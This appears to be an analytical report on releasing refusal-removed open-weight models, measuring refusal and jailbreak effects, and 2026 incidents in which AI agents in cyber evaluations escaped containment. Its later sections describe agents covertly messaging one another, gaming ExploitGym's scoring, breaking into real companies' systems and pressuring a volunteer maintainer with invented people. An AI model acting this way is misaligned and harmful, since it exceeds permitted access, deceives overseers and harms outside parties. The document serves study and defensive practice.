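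In 2025 Young published a record of the internal feature he had removed from each model. With this record, a person who has the original weights of one of these models and a public tool is close to having the altered version, so restricting the altered weights protects less than it seems to.

The order of the table can also change when the models differ. A universal jailbreak for the most capable hosted model may be more useful to an attacker, until the developer blocks it, than the altered weights of a small model. The small model may answer every question but lack the information needed to help.

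### The defence that similar models already exist

Researchers who release altered models often argue that doing so adds little marginal risk because similar models are already available. This argument can be good, but it depends on what counts as similar. Shi and colleagues themselves note, citing Kapoor and colleagues (2024), that people dispute how an open release affects marginal risk.

Young defends his release by noting that other people had already published refusal-removed versions of nine of his ten original models. He claims only that comparable models exist, not that they work equally well. If an earlier version still refuses half of all harmful requests and his refuses almost none, his release gives the public a model that complies with many more of them. Young tested how thoroughly refusal had been removed from the earlier versions of five of the nine models, so readers can estimate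 the difference for those five.

A public method is also a weaker precedent than a public model. Shi and colleagues argue that their attack isn't new because other researchers published it, with code, in 2024. But they also report that the standard version changes almost nothing in a model with the design they studied, without giving any sign that it failed. Someone with only the published method would still have to do real work to alter such a model, and releasing a working altered copy would spare them that work.

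It also matters how easily people can get and run the earlier version. A refusal-removed model that only a specialist can install isn't equivalent to one that runs on a laptop after a single download. If the earlier version disappears, a second release also keeps such a model easier to find than it would otherwise have been.

If anyone really can already get an equivalent model, researchers can too, and another copy adds as little to science as it does to misuse. A researcher therefore needs a specific reason to publish hers, and Young's is the need for exact copies. Russinovich also started from the fact that attacks which remove refusal are already public, but he decided not to distribute the models he had attacked.

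In his 2025 paper, Young argues more broadly for openness by appealing to Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. He writes that refusal is only "a speed bump" if anyone with the weights and an online tutorial can remove it. That is a good reason to warn people who rely on refusal, but it doesn't show that they need a copy of the model with refusal removed.

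### How small releases add up

The number of refusal-removed models in circulation is large but uncertain. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for refusal-removed models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It identified 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. A language model sorted the results, and nobody checked its labels by hand or measured how often it was wrong. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) had earlier gathered 17,104 models for *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, starting from a list of 1,825 that were more clearly labelled. Many of the 17,104 were only candidates that had turned up in searches for a suggestive term or the name of a popular model.

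According to 10a Labs, at least 1,055 accounts produced the original models, and 61% of those accounts published only one each. Each of these publishers could truthfully say that one more model hardly mattered, because it was less than 0.03% of the total, and every new model makes the next look less important. Together, though, they published roughly 640 models, nearly a fifth of the originals.

However, the number of models released is a poor measure of the danger. An attacker who already has a good refusal-removed version of a model gains almost nothing from a tenth. A release helps an attacker more if it is the first altered version of a capable model, works clearly better than earlier versions, or is much easier to run. By this reasoning, Young's OLMo 2 models deserved more caution than all the versions he made of models that others had already altered.

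Some evidence suggests that ease of use matters more than supply. 10a Labs also counted 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend refusal-removed models, and its language model labelled a quarter of them explicitly malicious. New applications became much more common from mid-2025, several months before the supply of altered models jumped. One family of models that is particularly simple to install accounts for 30% of the applications. The timing doesn't prove what caused the growth, but it is consistent with programmers choosing models for convenience rather than novelty.

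Releasing attack code can affect the number of refusal-removed models more than releasing any single model does. Before November 2025, people published about 89 original refusal-removed models a month. Then a free tool reduced the work to a single command, and the rate rose to about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. A little over half of the new models were made with the tool. Excluding those, the rate was still around 155 a month, so the tool probably explains much of the increase but not all of it. This supports Shi and colleagues' decision to keep their code private, even though an unskilled person would want the finished weights rather than the code.

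Earlier judgements about openness may also need revisiting as these numbers grow. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and advised the government to build the capacity to monitor them and act if necessary. That conclusion covered open-weight models in general and predated most of the altered models in 10a Labs' count.

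### What hosting sites can control

The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes technical methods of reducing the risks of open-weight models as immature, so limiting those risks depends more on the sites that host downloads.

Sites can take down models whose refusals have been removed, but 10a Labs argues that this barely reduces supply, because other accounts have made an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original. That average is misleading, because about 1,800 of the copies were made from one account's 192 originals. The other originals average about 1.9 copies each, and some may have none. Taking down an original with no copies could work quite well, at least against people who haven't already downloaded it.

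Fewer people made the copies than made the originals. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, so a site would affect far more downloads by setting rules for the busiest copiers than by pursuing hundreds of people with one model each. One of the three accounts, which had 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says that these models survive in other copies. Counting how many survived would give better evidence about the value of removal than the average does.

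Researchers can also ask a site to restrict access to their models. Automatic approval, which Young used for OLMo 2, accepts everyone but creates a record that might help trace a leak. With manual approval, somebody has to judge each request and can refuse it, but a single approved person can still upload a copy elsewhere. If researchers publish a model with no existing equivalent, manual approval seems worth the extra work.

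### What conferences ask

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist that is printed with the paper. Authors must state whether they describe safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. The guidance suggests usage guidelines, access restrictions or safety filters. It also says that many papers don't need safeguards and that authors should make a "best faith effort".

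These suggestions suit an ordinary model better than one altered not to refuse. A filter would defeat the purpose of the alteration, and anyone with the weights could run the model without the filter. Usage guidelines affect only people who intend to follow them. Restricting access is the only suggestion that could stop a malicious user.

Agnihotri and colleagues, whose paper appeared at a NeurIPS workshop, answered the question with "No" and explained, "Work is open-source and we are not the police." This misses the point, since the question was about how they had handled their own release, not whether they would police others. Yet elsewhere on the same checklist they indicated that they were releasing no new models. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026), a paper on changing the facts a model has learned, gives the opposite answer, "Yes", on the grounds that it comes with code and instructions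 but no altered model. Young, who released 41 altered models, wrote a 2026 ethics statement that is far more thoughtful than Agnihotri and colleagues' reply.

NeurIPS's reproducibility rules don't require authors to publish dangerous artefacts such as altered weights. Authors must give readers some reasonable way to check the results, but detailed instructions or access for registered users can be enough. They may also withhold code unless it is central to the contribution, as it would be for a new benchmark.

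General codes of ethics have had limited effect. The papers in Lent and colleagues' survey came from venues that hold authors to the Association for Computing Machinery's code, yet half of them passed review without discussing ethics. Lent and colleagues also criticise a 2023 checklist whose questions include whether anybody could use the work to harm or oppress a group. In security research the answer is nearly always yes, so the question doesn't distinguish a table of refusal rates from a working attack.

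A more useful form would ask authors to list each artefact they are publishing, identify the closest equivalent already available, say whether they had tested that equivalent, and explain why readers need the new one. Reviewers could check most of these answers in an afternoon. The form would also show authors which artefacts need the most care before release, namely those with no known equivalent.

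## How to measure refusal without producing more harm than needed

Researchers have less to withhold if their experiments produce a smaller amount of dangerous material. How much a test has to produce depends on what the tester wants to know. "The jailbreak worked" can mean that the model answered, that its answer was correct, or that the answer helped somebody do something they could not have done otherwise, and each of these claims needs a different test.

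### Three questions about one answer

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot about growing a dangerous bacterium and gets two pages of text in reply. She can tell whether it refused by checking only whether the text tries to help. She needs a microbiologist to judge whether the answer is any good, unless she switches to a different task whose answers she can look up. To measure uplift, she has to compare what people achieve with the model against what they achieve with a search engine and older models.

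| Question | A suitable test | Dangerous material it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model refuse? | Send a fixed set of harmful requests and label each reply | One label per reply, plus a small sample for people to check |
| Is the answer any good? | Set tasks with known answers, in harmless subjects where possible | None for harmless tasks; full answers and expert readers otherwise |
| Does the answer give uplift? | Compare people working with and without the model | Often none, if a harmless task needs the same skills |

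A refusal rate can hide what a model is able to do. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, gave OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model a set of long questions about creating biological threats. The version OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused them, so its score was not evidence that it lacked the knowledge to answer. A copy the researchers had trained to comply, and to do better at biology, scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%.

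### Letting software grade the answers

*SORRY-Bench* (2024), a refusal test with 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, counts a reply as help only if it contains substantial content that directly assists with the request. A model can apologise and then comply, or begin with "Sure" and write nothing useful, so testers who cut every reply off after a sentence to avoid the dangerous detail will mislabel some of them. Young compared a count of refusal phrases near the start of each reply with the labels of an automatic judge that read more of it. The two methods gave similar refusal rates on average, but their rates for individual models differed by a mean of 7 percentage points.

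A safer arrangement is to let software read the whole reply and record a label, so that people read only a sample. This works if the labels are accurate. Young takes his figures on accuracy from *SORRY-Bench*, for which six of the researchers labelled 7,040 replies by hand and then measured how well various automatic graders agreed with them. They used Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

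κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

About 70% of the replies were refusals. Two graders who each randomly labelled 70% of replies as refusals would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so raw agreement overstates how good a poor grader is. The last column below assumes that the grader and the people labelled the same share of replies as refusals.

| Grader | Kappa against human labels | Approximate raw agreement |
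|---|---|---|
| Matching refusal phrases | 0.37 | 74% |
| WildGuard, a public safety classifier | 0.61 | 84% |
| GPT-4o, with instructions | 0.79 | 91% |
| A small open-weight model fine-tuned on human labels | 0.81 | 92% |

Unlike GPT-4o, the small fine-tuned model runs on the tester's own machine, so she doesn't have to send harmful text to another company for grading. However, its score somewhat overstates how well it grades, because the researchers trained and tested it on replies to the same 440 requests. It may do worse on new requests.

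Graders also disagree with one another. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test of models that look up documents before answering, two pairs of automatic safety judges had agreement scores (kappas) of only 0.47 and 0.48. Averaged over many replies, though, the judges' scores showed broadly the same trends. Automatic judges are therefore more reliable for comparing two models' refusal rates than for measuring either rate exactly.

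Even that comparison can fail if one model is a copy with its refusals removed and writes in ways the judge handles badly. Young's two judges agreed well on altered models (kappa 0.82), but he warns that judges can make the same errors. WildGuard's developer also makes the OLMo models in his study and trained them partly on prompts from WildGuard's data set.

Grading errors matter most when a model seldom refuses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an altered model refuses 100 of 1,000 requests, and the grader mislabels one refusal in ten and one helpful answer in ten. It will count 90 of the real refusals and another 90 of the 900 helpful answers, and report a refusal rate of 18% when the true rate is 10%. Sending more requests would only make the wrong figure more precise. Testers who know both error rates can correct it:

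(0.18 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.10) = 0.10

To learn the graders' error rates, people have to read some of the replies. For each pair of models compared, Young suggests that people label about 100 replies on which the graders disagree and 50 on which they agree. If the graders err on about 10% of the disputed replies, a sample of 100 would estimate that rate to within about six percentage points. Young did not do this himself, but 150 replies is a modest amount of reading to check thousands of labels.

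### Compliance is not competence

Young cites several studies as evidence that a model can stop refusing without becoming able to do the task. One of them, *Ablating Safety* (David and Gervais, 2026), suppressed refusal in three small Qwen models. The models each received 30 defensive security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, and 10 harmful requests outside any legitimate security work. The average rate of unsafe compliance with the harmful requests rose from 0.10 to 0.47, while the average score on the security tasks, on a scale of 0 to 1, rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

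Lack of skill and a low initial refusal rate could both explain the small gain on security tasks. The original models refused only 17% of these tasks, and the altered ones still refused 11%. The score rose in the two larger models, so it must have fallen in the smallest, and in a smaller pilot it fell in all three. Fine-tuning the models on security examples raised the average score to 0.87, with unsafe compliance at 0.13. The models therefore mostly lacked training for the tasks, although some of that gain may come from learning to answer in the form the scoring rules require.

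The figure of 0.47 also needs careful reading, because David and Gervais counted an answer as unsafe if it did not refuse and used the language of a procedure. A confused list of steps would count as much as a correct one. The figure shows that the models became more willing to answer, but not how dangerous the answers were.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the quality of answers directly, without any dangerous ones. They taught models to refuse harmless subjects, such as school mathematics, used jailbreaks to get round that refusal, and checked the answers against the known solutions. They call the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

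jailbreak tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

"Before" means the model that had never learned to refuse mathematics, and "after" counts only the questions that the jailbroken model answered. In the worst case the tax was 92%, which would reduce a model's accuracy from 94% to less than 8%. A test that measured only refusal would still count that jailbreak as a success.

However, 92% was the largest loss in a wide range. Some of the eight jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, and a jailbreak's success at getting answers did not predict how much accuracy fell. In a variant with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest loss was 26%. The loss also seems to shrink as models improve. Nikolić and colleagues found no such trend across three sizes of Llama model, but *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that jailbreaks reduced the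 performance of Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 by an average of 33.1%, and that of Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking effort, by only 7.7%. A developer therefore can't assume that a jailbroken model will give bad answers, and a tester has to measure the loss for the model and jailbreak in question rather than assume the answers are good.

Removing refusal can also change decisions unrelated to refusal. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) asked two open-weight models and a refusal-removed version of each to predict whether 60 shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall, over 18 weeks. Each version made 5,400 predictions from the same briefing material, and none refused. The altered Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the altered Qwen model 7.4 points more often. Expressed confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen.

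This draft shows that a refusal-removed copy can differ from the original in more than refusal. It doesn't show that every method of removal makes models optimistic, because it is one independent researcher's work on a single financial task, and both altered models came from the same person. Some differences may come from the packaging. Fafuła discarded a run because the altered Gemma model came with an outdated template that garbled its instructions. Researchers who use an altered copy to estimate what the original can do should first compare the two on harmless tasks.

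### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused, although anyone could train the refusal away. They wanted to know how capable gpt-oss could become in biology and cybersecurity, how much it would gain from further training, and whether the result would exceed the capabilities already available to people.

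The researchers imagined an attacker with technical experts, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who still could not build a model like the one being tested from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training system. One round of training brought the refusal rate close to zero with no loss of general ability. Other rounds aimed to make the model as capable as possible in biology, with the help of a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using 264 practice puzzles.

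The altered gpt-oss was compared with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most an attacker could get by jailbreaking it. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. If the altered gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was presumably below the threshold too.

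In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and scored lower on the rest. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. The original model had never refused those tasks, so refusal had not been masking any ability. None of the models completed the simulated network attacks without hints.

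OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI then released the original model but kept the altered versions private and described the training only in general terms.

The study was much more informative than a refusal rate would have been, but it is open to several objections:

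- It shows the worst that OpenAI managed, which may fall short of the worst possible. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and that they did not put back the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.
- They did not give the other open-weight models the same training. This probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, so the objection works in favour of the release.
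- Most of the tests were harmless substitutes, and the researchers compared scores. They did not compare people working with and without the model, so the study gives only indirect evidence about uplift.
- OpenAI designed the study, ran most of it and decided on the release, and nobody outside can repeat the tests on the private weights. SecureBio's part in the work reduces this problem without removing it.
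- The comparison describes the models available in August 2025. A developer planning a release now would have to repeat it with current ones.

The study also created a more dangerous model than the one OpenAI wanted to release. That seems justified before an open-weight release, if the company can keep that model secure. An academic who wants to know how easily refusal can be removed does not need to train the model in biology or hacking.

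### How many requests are enough

A small sample says little about a refusal rate. Suppose a model refuses 5 of 13 harmful requests, or 38%. If the 13 are a random sample of the requests that matter to the tester, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 18% to 64%. These limits come from Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples than the more familiar "plus or minus" calculation. With *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of requests and *z* = 1.96, it is:

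[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The model might refuse most requests or fewer than one in five. For larger samples, a simpler formula gives the number of requests needed for a chosen margin *m*:

n = z² × p(1 − p) / m²

Estimating a refusal rate near 50% to within five percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 385 requests (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05²). The table also shows how many harmful answers to expect if the model complies half the time.

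| Margin either way | Requests needed | Harmful answers to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 97 | About 48 |
| 5 points | 385 | About 192 |
| 3 points | 1,068 | About 534 |

Halving the margin of error in a refusal rate takes about four times as many requests and produces about four times as much harmful text, so testers should decide how precise the estimate needs to be. One clear failure is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, but comparing two models that both refuse about half the time may take several hundred requests to each.

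Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses at least 95% of a certain kind of request. If the claim is true, the chance that the model complies with four or more of 20 randomly chosen requests is at most 1.6%. A tester who sees the model comply four times can therefore stop and reject the claim. If the model really complies half the time, she is almost certain to see four compliant answers in the first 20 requests, which would produce about ten harmful answers instead of 192.

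A tester has to fix the stopping rule in advance. If she checked after every reply and stopped as soon as the results looked bad, she would reject true claims about a model's refusal rate too often. She could, for example, plan up to three separate batches of 20 replies and reject the claim if any batch contains four or more failures. The chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim is then at most about 4.7%.

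These figures assume that the requests are independent, and 385 rewordings of ten requests are not. David and Gervais had only ten harmful requests per model. In one model, compliance went from none of the ten to four, but the intervals for those two results, 0% to 28% and 17% to 69%, overlap. When they repeated the test on that model with some randomness in its replies, the altered version complied 53% of the time, so the increase is probably real. But the repeats used the same ten requests, so the size of the increase remains uncertain.

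Testing a model with more harmful requests doesn't correct for variation in the process used to remove refusal. Young repeated that process on two small models with a different random starting point. The refusal rate changed in all ten comparisons, by a median of 9.4 points and in one case by 25.2. A study of removal methods may therefore learn more from repeating the removal than from sending another thousand harmful requests.

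### When a harmless task can stand in

Nikolić and colleagues offer the clearest example of a harmless substitute. Besides teaching models to refuse mathematics, they rewrote school math problems so that a model's existing safety training would react to them. A problem about apples became one about bombs, with the same numbers and answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of these problems, and a jailbroken answer contained only the solution to a math problem. To make sure the strange wording itself didn't confuse the model, they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that the model solved in that form.

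Substitutes work well for studying a model's ability and how jailbreaks affect it. They work less well for measuring how often a model refuses truly dangerous requests, because refusal depends heavily on the subject. Across the 56 models in *SORRY-Bench*, average compliance was 9% to 11% for harassment, sexual crimes and child-related crimes, while most models readily gave legal advice. A model's refusal rate for legal advice therefore can't be used to estimate how often it would refuse to help with a weapon.

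For a dangerous subject, a tester can send the real requests, have software record whether the model refuses, and measure ability separately on harmless questions that need similar knowledge. Most of OpenAI's biology tests for gpt-oss were of this kind, and only one of the internal tests provoked many refusals. These two measurements can't show whether a particular jailbreak makes the answers to the dangerous questions worse. Nikolić and colleagues would like developers to give researchers access to versions of their models that were never trained to refuse, so that testers can measure this. Testers could compare jailbroken answers with those versions' answers in fields such as cybersecurity, where software can check whether an answer works.

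### Storing and deleting the answers

Testers often have good reasons to keep harmful answers for a while. Young could run a second judge because he had stored the replies. He also reused the replies from 19 of his models in a companion study instead of generating new ones. Testers may also need the answers if reviewers question the grading.

How long to keep the text of the replies depends partly on the model. With an open-weight model, a researcher who has saved the weights, requests and settings can usually reproduce much the same replies, so she can delete the text soon after checking the labels. A hosted model may change within a week, and the stored replies may then be the only evidence of how it behaved. It is reasonable to keep an encrypted copy until reviewers have finished and the developer has had time to dispute the result. After that, the labels are enough for most purposes.

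Before sending the first request, researchers should decide who may open the files and on what date they will delete them. They should also account for copies in backups, in error logs and with any outside company that runs the grader. Mistakes at publication are easier to catch automatically. David and Gervais replaced the harmful answers in their public files with redactions, and their automatic check found none left. For high-risk audits, they prefer to suppress refusal only while the model is running, because this leaves no altered weights to guard.

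### The people who read them

Researchers check grading software against human labels, and people have to read the replies to produce those labels. For *SORRY-Bench*, about 2,100 of the 7,040 replies complied with an unsafe request, on subjects including self-harm and sexual crimes. Even if the six readers divided the work evenly, each read almost 1,200 replies.

A later study can be much less demanding for its readers. If they are only checking a grader, a sample like Young's 150 may be enough, and a reader deciding whether the model refused can stop at the first passage that clearly helps with the request. A study leader can also mix harmless replies with the disturbing ones, limit the hours in one sitting, pay for counselling and let readers decline particular subjects. These measures matter most for students, who may find it hard to refuse a supervisor.

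Having experts review technical answers carries a different risk. Instructions for making a pathogen may not upset a microbiologist, but she is one of the few people who could use them, and checking their accuracy would teach her which parts are right. Two vetted experts reading a few complete answers are better than a large panel reading hundreds. A study that only measures whether the model refused doesn't need expert reviewers.

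## Evaluations with reduced safeguards that reached outside systems

An agent can do damage while its test is running, whereas a harmful written answer does none until somebody reads it. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and AISI all disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against real companies or people. At least three of the five had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. That left containment as the main protection for everyone outside the test, and in each case it was missing or too weak.

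### OpenAI's test and the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to test how well two models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, and the other was a research model that the company never meant to release. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The agents also lacked the products' standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions.

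OpenAI says the GPT-5.6 Sol agents had "reduced safeguards", which doesn't necessarily mean that anyone had removed their refusal training. Refusal may have mattered little anyway, as in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of gpt-oss.

OpenAI ran each agent in its own isolated environment, with a few shared internal services but no direct internet access. It assumed that agents in separate environments could not work together and that the shared services would not give them further access. Both assumptions had already proved false in May, when agents in training runs left messages for one another and some reached the internet against the rules. An internal team noticed some of this around the time it happened.

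On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity knocked out one of the shared services, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the gaps it had found and reported the flaw to the software's maker. It restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7, and agents reached the internet again within about a day.

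From July 11 to July 13, agents looking for answers to their tasks broke into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19, another alert led OpenAI to investigate the evaluation. On July 20, it linked the evaluation to the intrusion, informed Hugging Face and began containment.

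The problem with the June 27 decision is easier to see in hindsight. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so an alert about hacking can look like a sign that the test is working. With a written list of permitted targets, the responders could have asked a simpler question, whether the agents were interfering with anything not on it. The answer would have been yes, because they had already found that the agents were misusing a shared service.

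Restarting the tests is harder to defend. By July 7 OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of part of its infrastructure. It repaired the flaws those agents had used but kept relying on shared services to contain the next agents, which found other flaws. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages between agents. It should have required an explanation of those messages before resuming the tests.

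The choice of tasks contributed too. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the people who built ExploitGym had said that some might be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the break-in. Agents probably spent longer on the tasks they couldn't solve, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the discussion the longer they were allowed to work. A task that no model has solved may still be solvable. But OpenAI had set many agents to work for a long time on tasks it had not shown to be possible.

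METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents took part in the unsanctioned communication. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it. According to the text as reposted by beSpacific (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and focused on July 7 to July 13. Their work is therefore better evidence of what the agents did than of why staff let the June run continue.

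### Four developers and one contractor

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its past test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. All six involved test environments from Irregular, a contractor that simulates computer networks for such evaluations.

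Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and another company. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden information it had to find. In one scenario, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and in four runs Claude ended up attacking that company. It obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

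The three models responded differently to signs that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but the model continued. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

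On July 29, the contractor Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also exploited a real website during Irregular's tests (OpenAI, 2026). Meta made a similar announcement a week later. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes Meta's case to a configuration error. Meta blamed Irregular for the error and promised a full retrospective once it had the facts, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*.

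Of the cases at Irregular whose month is public, Google's was the second oldest, after Anthropic's first, but the last to be disclosed. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports Google's account that in May, Gemini entered protected systems at three companies, then stopped when it determined that they were real. Google detected the incidents in July, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*, but confirmed them publicly only on September 18, after a newspaper report. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google had seen no need for an announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended.

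That reasoning sets the standard too low. A model that stops itself after entering someone else's system limits the damage, but the test has already failed. Publication also helps other testers. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had gone public, which led to the discovery of a fault that affected three other developers.

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the contractor Irregular attributes the shared name to human error and says it left internet access on unintentionally. It reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 of those records would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six, so occasional spot checks would probably have missed the problem.

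Outside specialists said Irregular's account lacked detail. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the company never gave a total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that Irregular named nobody responsible for the corrections and gave no dates for them. The criticism matters because one contractor's mistake had affected tests for four developers, none of which noticed it for weeks or months.

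### AISI's deliberate internet access

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Between July 25 and July 28, it ran a simulated hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance. The volunteer had not agreed to take part in an experiment but had to block code that the institute's containment should have blocked.

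The prompt listed the simulated networks the agents were allowed to attack and some systems they were not. It didn't explain how they were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt gave agents the impression that they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its scope. However, AISI notes that agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

On July 28, the institute's security team spotted unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour, a far better response than OpenAI's in June. However, the activity had gone on for three days before general security monitoring caught it, and AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation itself.

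The table compares the cases. The press reports don't state which safeguards were off in the Meta and Google tests.

| Test | Safeguards off | Fault in the setup | Who was affected | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Classifiers, standing instructions, review of risky actions | Shared services that agents could exploit; tasks nobody had shown to be solvable | Hugging Face; one user account and one customer application at two other companies | Hugging Face on July 20; public on July 21 |
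| Anthropic, from April | Classifiers and monitoring, but not safety training | Internet access by mistake; a fictional target with a real company's name | Three organisations, and others that ran the malicious software | Irregular and the organisations on July 27, though one proved hard to reach; public on July 30 |
| AISI, July | Developers' cyber classifiers | Internet access by choice with no rules for its use; errors in some prompts | An open-source maintainer and other GitHub users | GitHub and its users before publication; OpenAI on August 3 |
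| Meta, date not given | Not stated | Internet access by mistake | One unnamed company | Irregular told Meta; public on August 5 |
| Google, May | Not stated | Internet access by mistake; a fictional target with a real name | Three companies | Google gives no date for telling the companies; public on September 18 |

A fourth incident at Anthropic followed, according to ETV Bharat, and in October the problem appeared outside cybersecurity testing. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that agents in an evaluation involving Trajectory Labs probed the research group's site and impersonated its staff. The agents reached no private data. The evaluation tested alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend, so testers can't assume that only hacking exercises need strict containment.

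### What the missing safeguards did and didn't cause

Anthropic's runs are the best evidence about refusal, because they used models with their safety training intact rather than the helpful-only versions the company sometimes tests. These models still broke into three organisations' systems, so this kind of incident can happen without removing refusal. The request was legitimate, so the models had little to refuse. The harm came from targets the testers had not known about.

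Running the tests without classifiers removed a barrier to the attacks. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked them, and OpenAI makes a similar claim about its own. But those safeguards would also have interfered with the tests, since the agents' assigned work was also to attack computers. OpenAI says its customer safeguards would have flagged high-risk answers in ExploitGym. A developer that wants to measure hacking ability therefore can't rely on these classifiers to prevent such attacks.

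After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the standing instructions and supporting software of OpenAI's coding product. This suggests that the company could have avoided much of the risk with little effort, without turning on any classifiers. However, it hasn't shown how the same change would affect scores on the intended tasks.

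A hundredfold reduction may not be enough in a large test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent in ten would otherwise attack something outside its task. After the reduction, one in 1,000 still would, so a test with 1,200 agents would produce about one such attack on average.

Weak isolation explains the cases at Irregular most directly. If the contractor had actually cut off the internet, none of the models could have reached a real company by the open path they used. Weak isolation explains less about OpenAI's case, where barriers existed but depended on software with undiscovered flaws, and the company was testing the models' ability to find such flaws.

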